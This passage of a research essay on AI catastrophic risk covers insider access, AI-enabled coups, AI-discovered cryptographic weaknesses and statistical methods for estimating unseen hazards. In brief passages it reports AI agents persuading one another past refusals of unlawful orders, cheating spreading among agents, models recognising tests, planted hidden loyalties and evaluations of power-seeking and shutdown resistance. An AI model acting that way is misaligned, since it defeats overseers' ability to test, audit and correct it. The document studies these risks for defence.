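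The conflict is smaller if policymakers distinguish between kinds of access. A company can keep a model's weights in a few well-guarded places and still let thousands of organisations use the model with safeguards. It can also report the model's abilities to legislators and independent auditors without giving them a copy. Good internal security helps against both dangers, because the controls that stop a foreign spy from stealing a model can also stop an employee from tampering with it.

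Safeguards that prevent the public from using an AI model for cyberattacks also apply to a parliament or newspaper trying to defend itself, while an insider may have a version of the model without these safeguards. Giving everyone that version would help criminals carry out attacks. It would be better to require several people from different institutions to approve any unrestricted use, and to store a record of it where the AI company's executives and the head of state can't delete it. Waiting for approval would slow urgent work, such as fixing a newly discovered software flaw, so the approvers would have to be available at short notice.

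*AI-Enabled Coups* warns against merging a country's AI projects into one unless necessary. Nonproliferation specialists may see a merger as the safest way to protect the technology from spies. Before supporting one, they should ask who could refuse an order from the project's director, and whether that person would learn of it in time.

### Trends that would settle the disagreements

The case for gradual disempowerment would be stronger if governments came to depend on AI companies for most of their revenue, if organisations that kept human review lost business to those that dropped it, and if voters chose to end a use of AI but officials could no longer do the work without it. Wide ownership of AI companies, or several examples of societies taking decisions back from AI without losing much, would weaken the case. Use of AI could rise whether or not people are losing power, so adoption figures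 alone are weak evidence for either view.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured how often conversations with an AI assistant could undermine a person's own judgement, which is a narrower risk than people losing power. The rate was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Conversations that appeared to have undermined someone's judgement were less common. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried minimal risk.

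These figures are a useful warning about personal dependence, but they don't test Kulveit and colleagues' main argument. A programmer can keep sound judgement while AI makes the job unnecessary. Programming had one of the lowest risks in the study, yet it is the work that AI companies have handed over to AI most completely.

There is some evidence of the opposition Jedlička expects. For example, members of the US Congress questioned OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. If lawmakers get answers and use them to change how companies deploy agents, that would be evidence that people can still correct the course of AI, while companies being able to refuse indefinitely would support the pessimists' view.

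The most worrying trends for coups would be armies giving AI systems under one person's command direct control of weapons, companies keeping their best models to themselves for longer, and auditors failing to find loyalties that researchers had planted in models. The risk would be lower if several independent developers stayed close to the leading edge and outside auditors regularly got full access.

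The July 2026 incident showed that there are already versions of AI models that lack the public safeguards and that only insiders can use. It also showed that one agent's message can overcome another's doubts, much as cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, they might therefore refuse orders less independently than people do. Developers could test this by giving groups of agents a simulated unlawful order from a senior official and counting how many still refuse after one agrees.

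## Risks from discoveries that AI makes

AI could also endanger people through its discoveries. Even if a research system obeyed its owners and nobody misused it, it might discover a cheap way to kill millions of people, or a flaw in something society relies on for protection, before any analyst had listed the possibility. The baseline list covers AI that helps people make familiar weapons, and *Converging Risks* mentions entirely new threats without examining them in detail.

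### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people can't tell which kind a technology is before they discover it, and they can't undo the discovery.

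Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over ten years. Humanity might recover from that, so a black ball (a technology that by default causes such devastation) would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. At present, governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and states can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. People's motives also vary, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they died with it. Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

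| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | A few people can cause mass destruction cheaply | Anyone can make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a source of electricity |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A state can destroy its rival's nuclear forces without fear of retaliation |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people each do slight harm, and the total is devastating | The climate is far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is |
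| 0, "surprising strangelets" | People cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment creates matter that converts everything it touches |

The possibility of igniting the atmosphere would have been a Type-0 vulnerability if the physics had been different.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis. Critics can point out that people have made thousands of inventions without drawing a black ball, although they could make that argument only if civilization had survived. A stronger objection concerns his possible remedies, which include intensive surveillance and much more powerful global government. A state that watched everyone closely enough to stop a lone bomb maker could also stop its political opponents, which would make it easier for a small group to keep power permanently.

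### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could make discoveries come much faster. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. If AI did as much research as all human scientists one year and both trends continued, total research effort would be about 13 times as large the next year.

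Technological progress would speed up by less than that, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think AI could produce a century's worth of progress in a decade or less. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of the past hundred years arriving in ten, while people think and governments work at their usual pace. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, two decades' worth of new technology would arrive before it finished.

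Uneven scientific progress could be more dangerous than fast progress across all fields. Scientists described nuclear winter 37 years after Hiroshima. If every science had advanced ten times faster, the gap would have been under four years. But if only weapons research had sped up, countries would have built far more advanced arsenals before anyone understood that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate.

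MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until better AI is available to advise people. They argue that other problems can't, because the important decisions will come before then. A cheap weapon would be one such problem if AI discovered it before AI could help people defend against it.

### What stays slow

Research involves more than thinking. If s is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking k times faster, then

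overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/k]

If k is 100, a project that spends half its time on experiments will finish only about twice as fast, and one that spends a tenth of its time on them will finish about nine times as fast. A better-planned project may need fewer experiments, and automated laboratories may run them faster, so s and the time left over can both change, but the growth rate of bacteria will still limit how fast some experiments can run. Weapons also need materials and manufacture, the stages that Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought would continue to hold beginners back.

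This objection is weak in mathematics, where s is close to 1. A mathematical attack on a computer system needs no factory, and once someone has written the program, anyone with a copy can use it.

Defenders can use AI too. In an August 2026 letter, technology companies argued that AI already helps defenders fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Whether that is enough depends on how much physical work each side has to do, since an attacker may need only one working method while defenders may have to replace equipment all over the world.

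### Two sets of cryptography findings

Cryptography is a good test of these arguments. It keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. RSA, a system widely used online, would fail if someone could quickly find the two prime numbers that its users multiply to make a public key.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which would exploit the behaviour of subatomic particles, could do this. Nobody has built one, but in August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to withstand such a machine. Organisations were already switching to these standards when AI companies announced two separate sets of findings in late 2026:

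| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| When the public learned of them | 30 November | 2 December, with more detail on 5 December |
| What remains secret | Little, since Anthropic published the main papers and proofs | The algorithms affected, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

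### The lattice results

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the ones used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Finding particular points in such a grid can be very hard. Designers often use "structured" lattices, which have a repeating pattern, because they make the cryptography more efficient. Two of NIST's standards depend on them: ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

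An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some structured-lattice problems. Anthropic published the attack with three other papers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that those three papers support the security of lattice systems.

The attack is faster than earlier ones only for very large lattices. A simplified example with invented constants shows how this can happen. If n measures the size of the lattice, suppose that

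old method = 2^(n/2) operations
new method = n^(16 × log₂ n) operations

The new method is far slower than the old one when n is 256, taking 2¹⁰²⁴ operations instead of 2¹²⁸. It is far faster when n is 65,536, taking 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ operations instead of 2³²⁷⁶⁸, but is still impossible to run. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by using more components of that size.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the lowest security levels of the two standards. The panel advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the old ones much more easily. It also recommended combining systems based on different mathematics and designing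 equipment so that its owners can replace an algorithm quickly.

The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, though perhaps not enough to make it practical. Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel said in The Standard's *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* that a practical attack would take many more surprising breakthroughs. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest systems available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

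### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to publish. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

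Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the discoveries break any algorithm completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. However, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

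The announcements changed some migration plans more than others. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a US government order in June 2026 had already set deadlines for agencies' most important systems. These systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by 2030 and to sign data by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration. In December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration.

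NIST (2026) issued a statement on 3 December. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, without giving dates. The NCSC kept its existing deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations might reasonably use that to judge how seriously to take the warning, though both companies may also want to set an example.

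### How much warning people had

People had long worried about code-breaking. In September 2025, the chairman of a company that sells post-quantum security warned in TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* that AI might threaten encryption before quantum computers do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but they gave the public four months' notice that AI could do this kind of work.

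The specific results were new even to specialists. A researcher who reviewed the lattice attack called it a surprise "as a theoretical matter" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). An analyst who listed "AI breaks encryption" as a risk in 2025 would have named the right danger without knowing which algorithm to replace or how soon. The episode is therefore a known unknown, and it provides little evidence about dangers that nobody has named.

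Defenders also had a head start because they were already preparing for quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since the world was replacing its cryptographic algorithms anyway. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

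The rest will take longer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them when a method becomes available. The researcher Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Information is at risk if

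x + y > z

where x is how long it must stay secret, y is how long the switch to new cryptography will take, and z is how long it will be before someone can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital needs ten years of secrecy for its records and four years to switch, and a practical attack is eight years away. Since 10 + 4 is more than 8, some records will become readable too early. Switching in one year would reduce the number at risk, but records that spies had already copied would stay exposed.

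The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" on the same day that it joined other agencies in denying that there was an immediate threat. Steve Povolny, a security specialist, said in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements concern different questions. They are compatible because an attack that nobody can carry out today can still threaten information that must stay secret for decades.

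### Whom to tell, and when

Anthropic showed the lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. Meanwhile, false rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew about the research, posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title on 29 November. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning.

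The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer, asked in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) why Anthropic had left it to outsiders to reassure the public. These are fair criticisms of the communication, but the delay seems easier to defend, because outside experts needed time to check whether a small change would make the attack practical, and two weeks is not long for that.

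The companies have kept the other weaknesses secret for longer, which deprives attackers of a recipe. It also leaves the owners of most computer systems unsure what to fix first. Whether secrecy helps depends largely on how soon somebody else will make the same discovery:

years of exposure = years defenders need − years attackers need

Suppose defenders need four years to respond to a vague warning, but two years if they know the details. Attackers need six months to use a published method, or three years to find it themselves. Publishing would leave people exposed for 1.5 years and secrecy for one year, so secrecy would be better. But if attackers could find the method in two years, secrecy would leave people exposed for two years, and publishing would be better.

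These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies has enough information to supply real ones. Two companies separately found weaknesses, which suggests that rediscovery may not take long, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. Governments can improve on both options by telling owners which systems to replace without explaining how to attack them. The NSA did something like this when it listed several unapproved methods for operators to find and remove, but it did not say that any were broken.

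Some people would prefer companies not to look for such weaknesses at all. According to The Standard, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". Anthropic and OpenAI argue in their joint statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. That argument is convincing for cryptography, where replacements exist, but it would be much weaker for a search for new pathogens, since a discovery might help attackers for years before anyone had a vaccine.

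Secrecy is also dangerous if the discovery is useful to those who hold it. If only one company or government could read other people's messages, it would have a considerable advantage in seizing power. Telling several independent institutions would reduce that danger but increase the chance of a leak.

### Why the findings are not an existential risk

The lattice attack would not work on any computer people can expect to build. The unpublished weaknesses may be more serious, but the companies and US and British officials agree that they pose no immediate threat. Organisations can also replace the affected algorithms with standards that don't have these weaknesses.

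People could recover from even a complete failure of public-key cryptography. Banks and governments could exchange secret keys in person, as they did before the 1970s, and store paper records. The disruption could easily cost more than $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey, but it would not permanently limit humanity's future. The failure would most plausibly lead to something worse by increasing the chance of nuclear war, since the systems covered by the NSA's warning include military command and control, and orders could be forged or intercepted during a crisis.

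Some other protections would be harder to replace. Nuclear nonproliferation relies on the difficulty of making fissile material. If AI found a way to enrich uranium cheaply in an ordinary workshop, inspectors could no longer rely on looking for large plants, and the result would be close to Bostrom's "easy nukes". Nobody is known to have found such a method, and the physics may not allow one. An analyst can list the technical obstacles that society relies on and ask how long each would take to replace, without knowing how a discovery might remove them.

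## Estimating how much a search has missed

Analysts can sometimes estimate how much a search for hazards has missed from what it found. Ecologists do something similar when they estimate how many species live in a forest without having seen them all. Their methods need repeated observations, such as a log of an AI system's failures. There are no repeated observations of human extinction, so estimates of existential risk rest on arguments and judgement, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting numbers are useful.

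### The chance that the next failure is new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War. Good published it in 1953, and according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) it has become a standard tool. The basic formula is

chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a company has logged 500 failures of an AI system, and 20 types of failure appear only once, the next failure has about a 20 ÷ 500 = 4% chance of being a new type.

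This works because, if someone looks at the 500 failures in random order, there is a 20 in 500 chance that the last one is the only example of its type and therefore new to them.

The 4% applies to the next failure, not the next use of the system. If the 500 failures came from 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will produce a new type is about 0.2%. The estimate can also be the same whether the search has missed one fairly common type or thousands of very rare ones, and it doesn't measure how much harm they would do.

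The formula assumes that observations are independent and that future use will resemble past use. A log of programming sessions is therefore little help in estimating what might go wrong in a hospital. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the method to software testing, where it can give an upper limit for the remaining risk even if testers have found no errors. But that limit covers only errors that the tests could have triggered.

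The result also depends on how finely analysts divide failures into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied a related measure, the share of real use that falls in situations with too few examples. They first sorted recordings from wearable sensors into 14 physical activities. When they also sorted by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement, the same recordings fell into 78 situations, and the share with too few examples rose. With an even finer division, about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples. Similarly, an analyst who treats every wrongly deleted file as a separate type of failure will conclude that almost every failure is new.

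Another problem is that testers may keep checking the estimate and stop when it looks good, which could be after a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit that remains valid whenever testers stop. The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session is below 10%. The money grows by 10% after each session without a new type and shrinks by 90% after each session with one.

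If the chance of a session finding something new is 10%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The gambler then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. A gambler who reaches $20, for example after 32 sessions in a row with nothing new, has good evidence that the chance of finding something new has fallen below 10%. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

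Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. An AI judge identified the failures, so the count excludes any it couldn't recognise. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could instead count a failure as new if their existing fixes would not have prevented it, which would make the categories more useful but require more judgement.

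### Comparing two teams' lists

If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many hazards there are in all:

total hazards ≈ (hazards team A found × hazards team B found) ÷ hazards both found

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40 hazards, or 30%. If it also found 30% of the hazards team A missed, its 30 hazards are 30% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards between them, so they have missed about 42.

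Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish appear in the next. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how software companies can use this method. One team looks for security flaws and leaves them unfixed, then another team searches the same code. A company can also plant flaws deliberately. If testers find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, there are probably about 40 real flaws in total, assuming the planted ones were equally hard to find.

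The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that every hazard is equally easy to find, and that people can tell when two descriptions refer to the same hazard. Teams that think alike will find many of the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. If the two teams in the example had 24 hazards in common, the estimated total would be 50, and they would appear to have missed only four.

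Obscure hazards cause the same error even if the teams never communicate. A system might have 50 obvious hazards and 50 that neither team has the knowledge to recognise. If each team finds 30 of the obvious ones, with 18 in common, the formula gives a total of 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50, which leaves out all the obscure hazards. Two teams that rely on the same language model for ideas could easily have this problem.

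Two groups can examine the same service and produce lists of risks that overlap little. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compares two such lists for British clinics that monitor patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service. One used SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, and found 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis and found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on each list matched any on the other, and both lists had little in common with the risks that staff had identified earlier through interviews and incident investigations.

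If 30 of the risks had matched, the formula would give a total of about 146, with 43 still missing. Fewer matches would make both numbers higher. But the researchers had trouble deciding what counted as a match, and added a category for partial ones. The groups also used different methods, and the SWIFT group had two hours while the other had six. The estimate is rough, but it is good evidence that one workshop is not enough even for a service much simpler than a general-purpose AI system.

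### When nothing has gone wrong

A developer might test a model for a particular failure and never see it. If the failure does not occur in n independent trials, a quick calculation known as the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people use the system ten million times a day, that allows for 10,000 failures a day. The 0.1% limit is 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to about 5% when p is 3 ÷ n, so a clean record would be unlikely at any higher rate.

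The 0.1% is an upper limit, not a best guess, because the true rate may be zero. Lowering the limit takes much more testing. To show that the failure would happen at most once a day in a system used ten million times a day, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The rule is most misleading when the trials are less varied than they look. If the 3,000 trials are minor rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, for which the limit is 10%. Extra trials also don't help if the model recognises them as tests.

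### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

When tests find no failures, developers can learn more by measuring how close each test came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that the model refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that each request would produce a harmful answer. They then used the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest requests in a much larger group would be.

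The forecast relies on a regular pattern at the dangerous end of the range. If p(n) is the chance of a harmful answer to a request that only 1 in n requests can match for riskiness, then for large n

−log p(n) ≈ C ÷ nᵏ

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test. As an invented example, suppose that p is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest 1 in 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The exponent has halved, and if it halves again with each tenfold increase, p will be 10⁻² for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answers, yet a larger group would contain a request that worked one time in ten.

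Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close. The method underestimated that request's risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

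These forecasts covered groups of requests at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but popular models answer billions of requests a day. They also depend on people continuing to make the same kinds of request, which is doubtful when attackers are looking for new methods. More fundamentally, analysts can't measure how likely a harmful behaviour is until someone has named it.

Later work has the same requirement but needs fewer tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collect harmful answers from an unsafe model and calculate how much less likely the real model is to give each one. For example, if the unsafe model gives an answer 10% of the time and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to give it, the real model's rate is 1 in 10,000. This method could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, while the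 rule of three, applied to 500 trials with no harmful answers, could only give an upper bound of 0.6%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more likely steps. If 1 in 10 requests makes a model use an unusual amount of computing power, and 1 in 10 of those makes it use an extreme amount, the chance of extreme use is 1 in 100. In tests on 12 models, the estimates varied widely with the model and the mix of requests, so a single figure for how often "AI" does something dangerous would mean little.

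### When the calculation itself may be wrong

For disasters too large to test, experts often calculate a probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

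where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues use a lower risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, which gives just over one in a million.

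A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They divide possible mistakes into errors in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. Their example of a modeling error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test, though physicists at Los Alamos now dispute the usual explanation of that mistake.

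Particle colliders are a more relevant example because some people feared they might destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that the chance of one such disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists calculated.

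Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that its safety case gave too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can make the same mistake about the first atomic tests. Their corrected risk figure was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on another complicated model. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the risk of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that small, almost any doubt about the argument behind it matters more than the estimate.

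One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the risk look too high. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but if the calculated risk is close to zero, the true figure can hardly be lower. Another is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the formula would forbid everything. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

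Checking an argument for safety against a separate one can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 1 million. Arguments that rely on the same theory or data provide much less protection.

The formula is easy to misuse because P(X|not A) is usually a guess. Many errors in a scientific paper, such as a wrong figure in a table, don't affect its conclusion. An analyst who counts every such error in P(not A), but chooses P(X|not A) as though the whole argument had failed, will exaggerate the risk. The formula is most useful for showing that a claim of one in a billion is not believable, but it can't establish that one in 100,000 is right.

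### Judging the risks nobody has foreseen

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord also estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen risk created by people would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 as well, AI that does not share human values at 1 in 10, and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had put the risk from "unknown consequences" at 0.1%, about 33 times lower than Ord's figure for unforeseen risks, but both figures are personal judgements.

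History gives some reason to take unanticipated risks seriously. If scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the next hundred years, they would have left out nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. Ord estimates that natural dangers such as asteroids are the least likely to end civilisation, and that dangers from technologies still in development are the most likely. If that pattern continues, the worst risks may come from technologies that nobody has invented yet. Some unanticipated catastrophes may already be possible, as nuclear winter was for decades before anyone described it.

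But the pattern is in Ord's judgements, not in a record of catastrophes, and it may have another cause. People know from long experience that large asteroids rarely hit the Earth, but they have no such experience with new technologies. A new danger may therefore seem likely mainly because nobody has had time to rule it out. Estimates of today's most alarming risks could fall as evidence accumulates.

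The list may also already include the important categories of risk. "AI takes control from people" covers many mechanisms that nobody has described, so discovering one might change how analysts explain that risk without adding a new one to the list. This is reassuring only if the category helps people prepare, and a government that has "AI" on its list may still have no defence against a particular failure.

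AI could matter more than any unknown risk because it might determine who controls the future. A powerful, well-intentioned AI might prevent other disasters, while a hostile one might leave people with no future to protect. This is a reason to work on AI first, but only if AI becomes that powerful before an unforeseen danger appears. Ord chose a figure no higher than 1 in 30 mainly because he expects humanity to take existential risks more seriously in future. That would help most with dangers from technologies that don't exist yet, and least with any that are already possible.

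### The dispute over probabilities of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates like Ord's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate risks from past cases, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution seem too different to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Estimates of AI risk therefore depend on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI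 would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The median "superforecaster", chosen for skill at predicting other events, gave 0.38%.

Forecasters' past records can't show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would push estimates of AI risk up.

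They object to using these numbers in public policy. They think governments that restrict people's freedom should be able to explain why, and that "an expert guessed 10%" is not an explanation. They accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. They also favour policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible.

Defenders of the estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vague judgement about probability, since different readers will interpret the word differently. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, who also had no large set of past launches to rely on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so officials have to use whatever rough estimates they have.

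This is a good argument for thinking about probability, but it doesn't make any particular figure reliable. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restricting AI, it also seems too uncertain to support their confident claim that restrictions would probably increase it.

Defenders also value forecasts because they show how opinions change with the evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But wars between states have many precedents, and evidence about this one was arriving daily.

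With AI, much of the evidence does little to separate the competing theories. In Bayesian statistics,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if theory 1 is true ÷ chance of it if theory 2 is true)

If an optimist and a pessimist both expect next year to pass without a catastrophe, a quiet year will hardly change either one's mind. They could make progress by agreeing in advance on an event to which their theories give different probabilities. Suppose the pessimist's theory gives a 40% chance that a company will lose control of a model for a week, and the optimist's gives 10%. If it happens, anyone comparing the theories should multiply the odds in favour of the pessimist's theory by four. The optimist and pessimist would still have to agree on what "lose control" means.

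### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can also hide how much its author doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen.

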